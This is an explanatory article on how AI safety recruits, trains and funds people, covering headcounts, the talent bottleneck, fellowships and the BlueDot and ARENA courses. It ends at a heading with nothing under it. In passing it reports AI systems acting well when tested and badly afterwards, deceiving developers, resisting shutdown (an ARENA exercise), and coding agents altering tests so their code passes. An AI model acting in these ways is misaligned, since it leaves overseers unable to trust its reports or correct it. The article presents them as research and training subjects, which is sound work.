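# Early-career routes into AI safety research: how the field recruits, trains and funds people, and how this affects its range of ideas

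## What AI safety research is and who does it

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. People in the field worry about harms ranging from a chatbot that helps someone build a weapon to a future system that pursues its own goals and resists being switched off. The field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that about 1,100 people worked in it full-time, at AI companies, non-profits, universities and government bodies.

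AI safety research has two main parts. Technical AI safety studies and modifies AI systems. AI governance studies the laws, institutions and company policies that shape how people build and use those systems.

### Technical work and governance work

Much of the technical work is measurement. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) give the example of testing whether a language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) will produce hate speech or explain how to synthesise a dangerous chemical. In red-teaming, testers pose as malicious users and try to trick the model into producing harmful output.

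Behavioural tests can miss problems because a capable model might behave well during testing and badly afterwards. Interpretability researchers therefore study the model's internal computation. Older methods mostly showed which parts of an input had the largest effect on the output. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers examine a neural network's internal parts to work out how it turns inputs into outputs, ideally in enough detail to predict and steer its behaviour.

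Other researchers work on training. In one common method, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model towards the answers that people preferred. This depends on people telling good answers from bad ones, which gets harder as models surpass their supervisors' knowledge. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that would still work at that point. In one proposal, called debate, a model gives an answer, a copy of the model attacks it, the original defends it, and a human judges which won. The human may be unable to check the answer directly but can see whether it survived the attack. To test a method like this, researchers can pick a task that the model does better than the supervisor but worse than an expert. The supervisor uses the method, and the expert marks the result. Researchers hope that methods that work in these tests will also work where no expert exists.

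The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in its guide *AI safety technical research*, places most technical work on a spectrum from empirical to theoretical. The theoretical end includes arguments such as instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to gather resources, because resources help with almost any goal.

Governance researchers write proposals for auditing AI systems, or for licensing models according to how much computing power was used to train them. McAleese's "non-technical" category also includes forecasters and campaign groups such as Pause AI. Some institutions do both technical and non-technical work. McAleese listed about 50 people at the UK's AI Security Institute as technical and another 25 as non-technical.

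### The disputed boundary

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for a broad definition, which they call the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This includes studies of racial bias in hiring software as well as studies of whether a model will deceive its developers. They expect that many people in the field would agree with this definition if asked, but complain that the same people often use a different one in their work.

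One rival definition restricts the field to catastrophic risks from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find it in the AI Alignment Forum's account of why the site exists and in introductory texts by well-known researchers. They also find it in the Wikipedia article on AI safety, which opens with a broad definition and then describes the field as particularly concerned with existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. Another definition treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, with that discipline's methods for identifying hazards and estimating their likelihood. This definition would exclude compute licensing and philosophical arguments about AI goals, though both are attempts to prevent harm.

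They choose between the definitions by asking which one best explains why the standard examples of AI safety research belong together and helps to reduce harm. They argue that the boundary of a field affects what researchers read, whom they work with, which projects get priority and which experts governments listen to. If a narrow label leads people to overlook useful work, some harm goes unprevented. Their own definition still excludes some work, they say, including research on who may legitimately hold power over AI, on justice for the victims of past harms, and on AI that helps people flourish.

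The case for a narrower field usually rests on the stakes. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, has argued that extinction would make every other issue moot, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has called the replacement of humans by AI a more serious threat than bias. These claims are about which harms deserve the most effort, so someone could accept them and still count research on bias as safety research. They do give a funder who cares mainly about extinction a reason to want separate names for the two kinds of work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's reply depends on their claim that separate names lead people to neglect useful research.

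Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, objects to the narrow sense on different grounds, arguing that a focus on extinction sidelines safety and systems engineers. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, describe how the idea of safety in AI has expanded to cover matters such as mental wellbeing, and decline to say whether this is progress. The labels have also shifted. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a researcher in the field recalls a colleague who did "just" alignment and not "that crazy safety stuff", and remarks that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite.

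AI ethics is a separate field from AI safety. It deals with discrimination, privacy and accountability, and has its own conferences. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), both fields began to take formal shape in the mid-2010s, and relations between their members range from open confrontation to attempts to bridge the gap. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped who writes papers with whom and found that over 80% of collaborations stay within one field or the other. A handful of authors account for much of the contact between the fields.

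*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten major conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Some of that gap comes from the classifier's instructions, which defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, and safety as research on misalignment, misuse and catastrophe. More telling evidence comes from the frameworks in which AI companies list the dangerous model abilities that would trigger extra safeguards. Most of these frameworks cover weapons, hacking and loss of control but not discrimination, though Silva names Nvidia and Cohere as exceptions.

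### How the field grew

AI safety research focused on catastrophic risk began largely outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* traces alignment research, the attempt to make AI act in line with human values, to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. Many prominent researchers say that his writing about self-improving AI and his Harry Potter fan fiction helped bring them into the field.

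Much of the discussion took place on LessWrong, an online forum for the rationalist community (people interested in reasoning well), and on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Some researchers still publish on these forums first, or only there. Even people who work in alignment have to earn the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong.

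Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to do good, was an early source of people and much of the money for AI safety research. Its members at first mostly supported causes such as malaria nets and deworming, and took up AI risk well before other donors did.

A few established academics took an interest. In a 2003 paper, Nick Bostrom, at Oxford, popularised the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips because making them is its only goal. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. But David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote off alignment as "very fringe".

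AI companies were more welcoming than universities and gave people who wanted to study alignment more resources and research time. DeepMind did this first, followed by OpenAI and, in 2021, Anthropic. Non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research let researchers work fast without a company's commercial pressures. Governments got involved late, with the UK and the US setting up AI safety institutes in 2023 and the European AI Office following in 2024. Paul Christiano has worked in all three sectors, first at OpenAI, then at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, which he founded, and then as head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

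Meanwhile, some of the founding organisations wound down. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024. McAleese dates the end of MIRI's technical research to the same year and lists MIRI as an advocacy group from then on.

AI safety is no longer a fringe subject, and computer science students now want to work on it. It reached a much wider public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic in a post that drew 159 million views. Newton's *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026) called existential risk a former "fringe obsession of Bay Area rationalists" that had suddenly become all anyone was talking about. The field's early history still influences who trains and funds newcomers, and critics say this history has left the field insular.

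### How many people work in it

McAleese estimated that the field had about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work in September 2025, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Two half-time researchers count as one full-time equivalent.

McAleese tried to list every AI safety organisation and found 70 technical and 49 non-technical ones. McAleese then estimated the number of staff at each from its team page, LinkedIn and its published output, and called each final figure "an intuitive guess". Curves fitted to the data from 2010 onwards show technical staff growing by about 21% a year and non-technical staff by about 30%.

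Those rates don't match the headline figures well. Growing from 300 to 600 in three years requires about 26% growth a year, and growing from 100 to 500 requires about 71%. The mismatch is partly because the 2025 list includes organisations that were missing from the 2022 one, so some of the apparent growth comes from better counting. The curves also give each organisation its 2025 size in every year since its founding. Google DeepMind, for example, is given 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year DeepMind began. One commenter who was around in 2015 thought that at most 30 people were doing this kind of research then, compared with about 50 on the curve, and McAleese agreed that the curve was too high. Inflated early years make growth look slower than it was, so 21% is probably an underestimate for technical work.

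Readers also disputed individual entries. McAleese had counted 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but a researcher there replied that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the risks of very advanced AI. Someone at CHAI said their own centre was undercounted, with about 18 technical staff rather than 10. They also pointed out that the list left out many Chinese groups, and academics who do safety research without calling it that. McAleese accepted that the total measures only people at AI safety organisations. Another commenter noticed that McAleese always revised past years' figures upwards, and inferred that the true current number might be 50 to 100% higher.

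Nobody seems to have repeated the whole count in 2026, but a Bloomberg column from March, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), gives a partial count for the companies. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, puts the figure at roughly 373 people, or 3.4% of the staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, with around 200 of them at OpenAI. McAleese's figure for OpenAI was about 25, including both technical and governance staff. Six months of hiring is unlikely to explain an eightfold difference. Mentat notes that the column doesn't define "safety", and a count that includes staff who police everyday misuse of a product will be far higher than a count of alignment researchers.

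Publications suggest that the lists of organisations miss many people. In Silva's data, safety papers rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The conferences nearly tripled in size over the same period, so the number of safety papers rose from roughly 35 to 1,300, far faster growth than any headcount shows. Some of this growth must come from researchers in neighbouring areas turning to safety topics, or starting to describe their work as safety research. Many of these authors probably don't work at any organisation on McAleese's list.

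### The usual way in

Newcomers usually start with a course, often part-time and online, that covers the main arguments and research areas. They then do a first project, small enough to finish alongside a degree or a job, which gives them something to show. The next step is a fellowship, a funded, fixed-length programme in which they do research under a mentor. After that they look for a job, or for a grant to continue independently. Whether the field is short of people at this last stage is disputed.

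Many people skip steps on their way into the field. 80,000 Hours says that exceptionally talented people have moved into technical safety from other quantitative fields in less than a year, but warns that the jobs can be very hard to get and that most applicants will need to gain experience first.

Some people do more than one programme. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 former fellows, counted direct moves between programmes. MATS, a large technical fellowship, shared 13 people with SPAR (part-time research projects), 9 with AI Safety Camp and 7 with ARENA (a programming bootcamp). The fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI had links of the same size with three other programmes, although all the governance programmes involved are at most half the size of MATS. These numbers are small for a dataset of more than 600 people, and they exclude anyone who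 went straight from a course into a job.

People can also take these steps in reverse order. Jazon Szabo was a summer 2026 fellow at ERA, another research fellowship. According to ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* (2026), Szabo already had a doctorate in alignment from King's College London and had completed two technical fellowships. Szabo was also teaching introductory courses at BlueDot Impact, where many newcomers start.

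## Is the field short of people?

People who run courses and fellowships often cite the talent bottleneck, the claim that a lack of suitable people limits the field's progress more than a lack of money or ideas. This claim could refer to at least five different shortages, and a remedy for one may not help with another. An introductory course helps if too few people apply for jobs, but an employer who already has hundreds of applicants and nobody free to supervise them would only get more applicants.

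Each shortage would show up differently:

- If the field lacked applicants, posts and programmes would attract few candidates, or employers would lower their standards.
- If it lacked mentors, employers with money and good candidates would still hold back because nobody could supervise a newcomer.
- If it lacked paid posts, people whom employers consider good enough would still fail to find work.
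- If it lacked money, employers would know whom they wanted to hire and be unable to pay them.
- If it lacked particular kinds of people, some vacancies would stay open for months while others filled quickly.

### What employers report

Applicants are plentiful. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026), which draws on 25 interviews with employers, recruiters and experienced professionals trying to enter the field, reports that one organisation received 670 applications for a single post. Fellowships turn away most applicants, but in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of published evidence on hiring, Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026. That is about twice the number McAleese found in the whole field a year earlier, although Zurek's figure may count some people more than once.

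The evidence is strongest for a shortage of experienced people who can supervise. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that organisations were turning down promising juniors because a senior researcher can mentor only a few people well. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, said on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in the episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that managers are stretched. He said some at OpenAI have 10 to 20 people under them, and he believed that one at Anthropic had 18.

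Fellowships seem to have less trouble finding mentors. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Kidd reports that applications to mentor at MATS were growing 2.2-fold a year, faster than applications to be a fellow. MATS accepted only 27% of those who applied to mentor in its winter 2026 programme. Supervising a fellow for three months is a much smaller commitment than hiring one.

Paid posts for beginners are scarce too. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 open posts at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only about four of them (6%) were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had senior job titles. The sample is small and leaves out jobs that organisations fill through personal contacts. The lack of supervisors may explain much of this, since an employer who can't supervise a beginner has little reason to advertise for one.

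Lack of money seems to limit larger employers less. Kidd says hiring managers tell MATS that they have the funds and a clear need, but that applicants fall short. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024), which MATS based on 31 interviews, reports that organisations with fewer than ten staff are more often short of money. Funders are also short of staff. Zurek cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide assess AI safety grants, too few to pursue every promising project.

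Some kinds of people are much harder to find than others. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) lists research managers, founders, mid-career professionals, and executives who have run teams of 30 or more. Zurek adds senior operations staff, who keep an organisation's hiring, finances and administration working. Employers want people who are both experienced and committed to reducing AI risk, but mostly find people who are only one or the other. In governance, Teichman's interviewees wanted people who had worked in government and knew how officials make policy, though Teichman spoke to fewer employers in this area.

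These sources are less independent than they look. 80,000 Hours built its list around a conversation with Kidd, Kidd advised on Teichman's report, and Zurek warns that much of the review relies on material from MATS. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* provides a separate check, and its interviewees also wanted people who could lead work independently from the start. MATS trains newcomers, so it would gain more from reporting that employers were desperate for them than from reporting this preference.

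### Why posts stay empty

An employer with 670 applicants can still leave a post empty if none of them meets a fixed standard. Kidd describes the standard as whether someone is good enough "to warrant the extra management overhead". Suppose a new hire would take up five hours of a senior researcher's time each week for a year. Hiring makes sense only if the newcomer would produce more than the senior researcher could in those hours. If no applicant would, another 670 similar applicants probably wouldn't fill the post.

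Employers also struggle to tell who would pass. Teichman found that they relied most on having worked with a candidate, or on a recommendation from a researcher they trusted, because ordinary academic references praise everyone. A fellowship gives them some of this evidence, but three months is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who works well under close supervision.

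This uncertainty makes some employers very cautious. People interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* described organisations that would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. One senior professional went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. A recruiter with experience in regulated finance replied that companies in that sector accept the occasional bad hire as a normal part of business, and worry more about leaving posts empty.

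Employers are probably rejecting some people who could do the work. One hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 applicants per round who looked ready to advance. But another organisation found that people with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did well. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* attributes the problem to a failure to match willing, skilled people to jobs. Measuring how much of the problem is poor matching would require tracking how well rejected applicants do elsewhere.

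### The multiplier argument

Another common argument for recruitment is based on how many careers it adds to the field, not on vacancies. The argument is that someone who persuades two equally able people to become researchers adds two research careers, and so does more good than someone who becomes a researcher and adds one. Kidd uses a version of it in *AI safety undervalues founders*, arguing that for the field to become 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, it needs people who multiply its capacity as well as people who fill individual jobs.

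The two-for-one calculation depends on five premises:

1. The two recruits would not have entered the field anyway.
2. They would do research about as good as the recruiter's own.
3. Both would find somewhere to do it.
4. Their work would make AI safer.
5. Recruiting them would cost the recruiter no more than one research career.

Small doubts about these premises add up. If half of all recruits would have come anyway, and only half of the others find a place, then two recruits add 2 × ½ × ½ = ½ of a research career. The recruiter would have done twice as much good by doing research. But a recruiter who brings in ten people over a career would still do more good by recruiting, because the same calculation gives 2½ research careers.

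The third premise looks weakest for beginners. If the number of posts is fixed, a recruit who gets one gets it instead of somebody else, and the field gains only the difference in quality between them. The premise is stronger for experienced people, who need less supervision and can supervise others.

Critics of Kidd's post attacked the fourth premise. One commenter wrote that multiplier effects are "difficult to get and easy to overestimate", because recruits tend to drift from the important problem to an easier and useless one. Another objected that growing the field mostly supplies staff to the leading AI companies, and that safety researchers there have felt pressure to play down the risks. If recruits' work does harm, recruiting more people like them increases the harm.

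Another, more general objection is that if everyone took the advice to recruit, nobody would do the research that gives recruiting its value. A recruiter can reply that the advice was never meant for everyone, and that the field has too few recruiters. That may be true, but it depends on the current balance between recruiters and researchers, which the two-for-one calculation can't establish. Recruits also need time to train and do their work, so the reply is weaker if dangerous AI systems arrive soon.

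### Connectors, iterators and amplifiers

Recruiters also have to decide what kind of researcher to look for. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, a 2024 report by MATS, distinguishes three types. Connectors open new research agendas by linking theoretical arguments about AI risk to experiments. The report gives Paul Christiano as an example. Iterators develop an agenda by experiment, using each result to decide what to try next, as Ethan Perez does at Anthropic. Amplifiers know enough to do research themselves but are most useful as managers and communicators who help a team grow.

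Most employers in 2024 wanted iterators above all. AI companies had long backlogs of experiments to run. Most small organisations had grown up around one connector's idea and had little need for another. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff put amplifiers first, because they had grown large enough to need help managing people and projects. Academics also mainly wanted iterators, but valued connectors more than the companies and small organisations did.

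Surveying existing employers is a poor way to estimate how many connectors the field needs. One reader compared it to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A new agenda may need a new organisation, which the survey would miss because it doesn't exist yet.

A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected that managers were the most important people their team was trying to hire. One of the report's writers replied that each manager lets a team hire five to ten more iterators, so a team can value a manager most and still need far more iterators. Many interviewees had asked for something like 50 iterators, 10 amplifiers and one or two connectors.

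Another reader doubted that so many iterators would be useful, since the first hundred people working on interpretability would already have done most of the easy work. The writer answered that each agenda could probably use more than a hundred iterators if it had enough managers and, to a lesser extent, enough money. If so, the large demand for iterators depends on finding people to manage them.

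Teichman found that employers still preferred iterators in late 2025. Most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine experimental work. Kidd instead expected amplifiers to become the most sought-after type within a year or two, he said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. On Into AI Safety, another podcast, he described training amplifiers as the easiest gain available in field-building.

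Both forecasts predict that demand for iterators will fall relative to demand for other types of researcher, but neither has much of a track record. The people MATS interviewed in 2024 disagreed about future needs. When a reader asked how well the report on those interviews had held up, MATS had not formally checked.

### Training for jobs outside research

Christopher Clay argued in *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* (2025) that the field trains too many researchers relative to other kinds of worker. Clay counted more than 20 full-time fellowships and knew of only three for non-researchers. Yet in a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism, leadership, policy expertise and media engagement came top as the most valuable skills to recruit for. The survey is only indirect evidence about AI safety, because effective altruism also covers other causes.

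Clay thinks this imbalance affects who gets other jobs. Winning a place on a research fellowship takes research ability and determination, so those who succeed tend to stay in the field. Some later move into policy, advocacy or management, where they rely on what may be their second-best skill. Someone who narrowly misses a research place might have been outstanding at advocacy but never finds a way in. Clay argues that employers make this worse by treating a fellowship as proof of commitment to AI safety.

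Clay imagines two candidates for a senior job managing people. One did MATS, became a researcher and was later promoted to research manager. The other has an MBA and years of management experience at a technology company, and discovered AI safety mid-career. Clay expects many employers to see the first as more committed, even if the second has put in a lot of unpaid effort.

An experienced hiring manager replied that they would choose the researcher, for a different reason. They could teach a researcher to manage people adequately, but couldn't give a manager enough technical understanding to set priorities. A former civil servant agreed, and said they had taught mathematics to non-technical staff at an effective altruist organisation, but all of them dropped out. These arguments are strongest for managers of technical teams, and give little reason to prefer a researcher for a job in media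 or political advocacy.

The hiring manager had hired several people who looked less committed to effective altruism than either candidate, but also conceded, in Clay's favour, that MATS has an advantage because employers know what doing well there looks like. The manager might have passed over two or three of those hires without someone who could recognise what made them stand out.

Another reader suggested that few programmes train operations staff because employers may not want beginners to practise on their organisations. A weak research project mostly wastes a mentor's time, but bad operations work can seriously damage an organisation. Some programmes have appeared since then. Zurek, for example, spent six months on a field-building track at the Astra Fellowship.

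### The shortage of founders

Founders could ease the shortage of posts, because new organisations create jobs. Kidd argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field gives potential founders too little reason to try. Researchers usually get more status than founders and often better pay, and they feature more in interviews and career guides. Funders have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of young organisations. Kidd also suspects that the cautious, theoretical people who worry most about AI seldom enjoy starting companies.

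Kidd, who runs a field-building organisation, declares a conflict of interest and admits to having less evidence than they would like. Kidd expects some readers to object that the field lacks enough good ideas to occupy more people, and replies that several agendas could absorb them and that new organisations are a way to look for more ideas. Others may worry that fast growth would lower standards, but Kidd argues that funders and advanced programmes can keep their standards high.

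In a critical response, one writer rejected that last answer, arguing that when the field attracts people and then turns them away, they stay and learn to look like good candidates, which makes good candidates harder to recognise. Kidd said that MATS had raised its standard with every programme and had felt little pressure to lower it. The critic thought that the typical fellow had become worse, because many no longer understood why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd cited better coding scores and mentor ratings, but these mostly measure research ability rather than the understanding that the critic found lacking.

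They also disagreed about what a founder needs to know. An ordinary start-up that makes something useless runs out of customers, but an AI safety organisation can please AI companies without reducing any risk, for instance by selling them training environments for their models. The critic therefore wanted founders who had developed their own view of the problem, usually by writing about it in public. Kidd agreed that founders should test their ideas thoroughly but didn't think they had to publish research to do so. Kidd knew of only two start-ups from the AI safety community that sold such products, compared with about 150 organisations promoting safety.

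It is unclear whether founders are scarce. Zurek found only anecdotes, and no incubator that had published evidence of a shortage. A new organisation would also need experienced leaders, and hiring them from existing safety teams would leave fewer people there to supervise juniors.

### AI agents and junior staff

AI agents are models that carry out long tasks, such as writing and testing a program, with little help. They could reduce the need for junior researchers, who have done much of this work. The most direct evidence comes from Teichman's interviews, in which employers said that senior engineers got much more out of agents than juniors did, because they noticed badly designed code and told the agent how to fix it. Juniors often accepted what the agent produced, and someone later had to rewrite it. The employers expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five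 years.

That is a forecast by employers, and the hiring data can't yet confirm it. The low share of junior posts in *AIS Hiring Snapshot* fits the forecast, but a count from one day can't show a decline. The lack of supervisors would also explain the low share equally well.

Agents still need people to direct them. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported in October that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes needed a human to steer or contribute. This may be changing quickly. DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published in late November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

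The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models averaged 65% on Epoch's marking scheme in October. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

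Those weaknesses are close to a lack of what Teichman's interviewees called research taste, the ability to choose promising questions and set priorities without constant guidance. They considered it perhaps a researcher's most important skill and one of the hardest to find. A junior who can run experiments but lacks this judgement now offers much the same as an agent does. Both also need senior staff to check their work, so they compete for the staff time that employers have least of.

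Young researchers may still have some advantages. Kidd thinks they may be particularly good with the new tools, because they have used them constantly and older colleagues have not. Junior researchers can also become senior ones. If every employer uses its spare supervision time on agents instead of junior researchers, each may get more done this year, but the field will train fewer supervisors when it already has too few.

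## Courses, bootcamps and part-time projects

Senior researchers have little time for beginners, so most people start with something that takes up little of their time. A reading course needs one facilitator for each group of about eight, and a hackathon lasts only a weekend. Bootcamps and part-time research projects need more expert help and take fewer people. All four let people try the subject before committing to a career in it.

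### University groups and career advice

Many students first come across AI safety in a university group that meets to discuss readings. MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) runs a course that begins with forecasts of AI progress, goes on to deception, oversight and interpretability, and ends with law and careers. In one week, MAIA asks students to make the best case for and against relying on interpretability to detect a deceptive AI. The readings include several papers from Anthropic and a well-known critique, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*.

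80,000 Hours reaches people who are choosing or changing careers. It publishes guides, gives individual advice and runs a job board, where several of the programmes below advertise. It also suggests candidates to employers. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), an audit of 17 training programmes, quotes 80,000 Hours' count of 15 hires where the employer had not otherwise been considering the candidate.

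### BlueDot's introductory course

BlueDot Impact grew out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021. Most of its participants now start with *AGI Strategy*, a free online course. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. The course takes 25 hours, over either five days or five weeks. For each of the five units, participants spend three hours reading and writing and two hours on a video call with their group.

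In the first unit, *Racing to a Better Future*, participants consider what kind of future they want. The second covers what drives AI progress and whether it will speed up. In the third, participants study one of four threats: concentration of power, a gradual loss of human influence, catastrophic pandemics, or the collapse of critical infrastructure. The fourth covers defences, which BlueDot sorts into preventing dangerous training, constraining what models can do, and withstanding the harm if both fail. In the last unit, participants choose an area, spend an hour on it and write a plan for what to do next.

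The facilitator Chris Strahle describes the calls in *How I facilitate* (2026). Two days before a call, Strahle asks who is preparing which topic, so that the group covers several. Participants write comments and questions in a shared document, then explain their topics to each other in small groups. Strahle raises a virtual hand when anyone talks for more than a minute or two. Strahle used to let unprepared people listen in silence, but found this disruptive and now asks them to move to another session.

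BlueDot rejects more than half of applicants, according to *Is the AGI strategy course right for you* (2026). Participants need no technical background, and an impressive CV isn't enough. BlueDot has turned down people from prestigious institutions who wrote three-word applications. It wants people who are already doing something, such as writing, building or applying for jobs, and whose plans are more specific than "apply for fellowships".

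Someone who finishes the introductory course has a certificate, a rough overview of the field and a plan, but not the skills to do research. To teach those skills, BlueDot offers more specialised courses in technical safety and governance, and a 30-hour project course with weekly mentoring. The project used to be part of the introduction. In early 2023, BlueDot's alignment course had eight weeks of reading followed by a four-week project, at about four hours a week. Newcomers now complete the introduction in roughly half the time and don't have to produce any research.

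### What BlueDot's participants went on to do

BlueDot had about 400 participants in 2022 and had trained more than 10,000 people by 2026, according to BlueDot Impact's *About us*. The 2026 total is around nine times the number of people McAleese counted in the whole AI safety field in 2025, although it includes people who took biosecurity courses.

The latest completion figures BlueDot seems to have published are two years old. In *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, Jones (2024) reported that 67% of participants attended the eighth session and 50% completed a project. BlueDot rated 56% of the submitted projects as high-quality. The current course is much shorter, so its completion rate may be quite different.

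BlueDot Impact's best-known result is that 37% of its 2022 participants later worked full-time on AI safety. The figure comes from *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact*, for which staff surveyed former participants in January 2024 and searched their public profiles for signs of safety work. They found 123 such people among the 342 offered places, which is 36%, not 37%. BlueDot had not reliably tracked attendance in 2022, so the 342 may include people who hardly took part.

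Of the 123, 18 were already working in the field when BlueDot accepted them. Another 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in it. Only 20 had expressed no interest in a safety career, and BlueDot believes most of these would not be in the field without the course. So the course may have brought in about 6% of the people who received offers. At BlueDot's estimated cost of £440 a student, that is about £7,500 for each of the 20, which would be cheap if BlueDot is right about them. BlueDot also credits the course with helping the other 85 find good jobs sooner, but the evidence for this is their survey answers.

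More recently, BlueDot has claimed on its home page that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months. Thomas-Walters complains that BlueDot doesn't define an impactful role, say how many people it counted or explain its method. The figure also seems too high for the size of the field. A quarter of the 10,000 people BlueDot has trained is 2,500, more than twice McAleese's total for the field, and BlueDot says on the same page that only a few thousand people are working to make AI go well. Either BlueDot counts many jobs outside AI safety, or the 25% applies to a much smaller group of graduates.

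### ARENA's bootcamp

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches the programming that technical safety research requires. It lasts four or five weeks and takes place at the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office that several safety organisations share. ARENA pays no stipend but covers travel, housing and meals, so the main cost to participants is a month or more of lost earnings.

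ARENA's ninth round ended in November 2026. For the eighth, in May and June, it received 571 applications and selected people using a coding test and interviews. It made 30 or 35 offers (its report gives both numbers), and 26 people finished. ARENA selects for technical ability. It also considers how likely applicants are to go into safety, because ordinary AI development uses the same skills. Twelve of the 26 had a doctorate or were working towards one, and eight came from safety work or another safety programme. ARENA says it is "not a true entry-level AI safety programme".

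The optional first week covers the basics of neural networks. In the second week, participants build a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and study how it works inside. The third week covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. In the fourth, participants build tests for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and in the fifth they do their own project. A typical day starts with a lecture, then participants work through exercises in pairs and call over a teaching assistant when they get stuck.

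ARENA publishes these exercises, so anyone can do them. One set is about how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes a sentence like "When Anna and Tom left the office, Tom gave the keys to", where the sensible answer is "Anna". Participants measure how much higher the model scores "Anna" than "Tom". They then change the second "Tom" to "Anna", which makes "Tom" the sensible answer, and the model scores "Tom" higher instead.

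Next they run the changed sentence again, copying in one piece of the model's internal activity from the original run. If the preference swings back towards Anna, that piece probably carries information the model uses to choose the name. They repeat this for every layer and word position to map where in the network the choice happens. According to a tutorial for the software library TransformerLens, the exercise follows a Redwood Research study that traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads (components that move information between words) in seven groups.

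Callum McDougall, who founded ARENA, added exercises in February 2026 and described them in *New ARENA material*. In one, participants examine an experiment in which a model took steps to avoid being switched off before it had finished its tasks. They vary the set-up to find out whether the model was resisting shutdown or had a more innocent reason, such as misunderstanding its instructions.

ARENA used to advise against using AI coding assistants for the exercises. McDougall now thinks more people should use AI to get through the material quickly, and do only the exercises that seem worth it by hand. In some exercises, participants have to work out why an experiment failed. This is useful practice for working with AI agents, which McDougall says write decent first drafts but may later alter the tests to make their code pass. It also addresses employers' complaint that junior staff accept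 an agent's work too readily.

In the eighth round, participants' average rating of their own skill rose from 3.0 to 6.0 out of 10 in reinforcement learning, and from 3.7 to 7.3 in testing models. They guessed that learning the material alone would have taken 9.6 weeks, about twice as long as the course. One said the main benefit was the structure and motivation to learn it at all. These are impressions, and a marked test before and after the course would be better evidence.

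The bootcamp's effect on jobs is harder to judge. Six of the 26 had full-time safety jobs to go to after the course, but all six had secured them before it began. Another six were in the middle of hiring processes, two of which came about through attending ARENA. Most of the others were applying or planned to. ARENA wrote the report soon after the course ended, before the results of those applications were known.

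### Part-time research and hackathons

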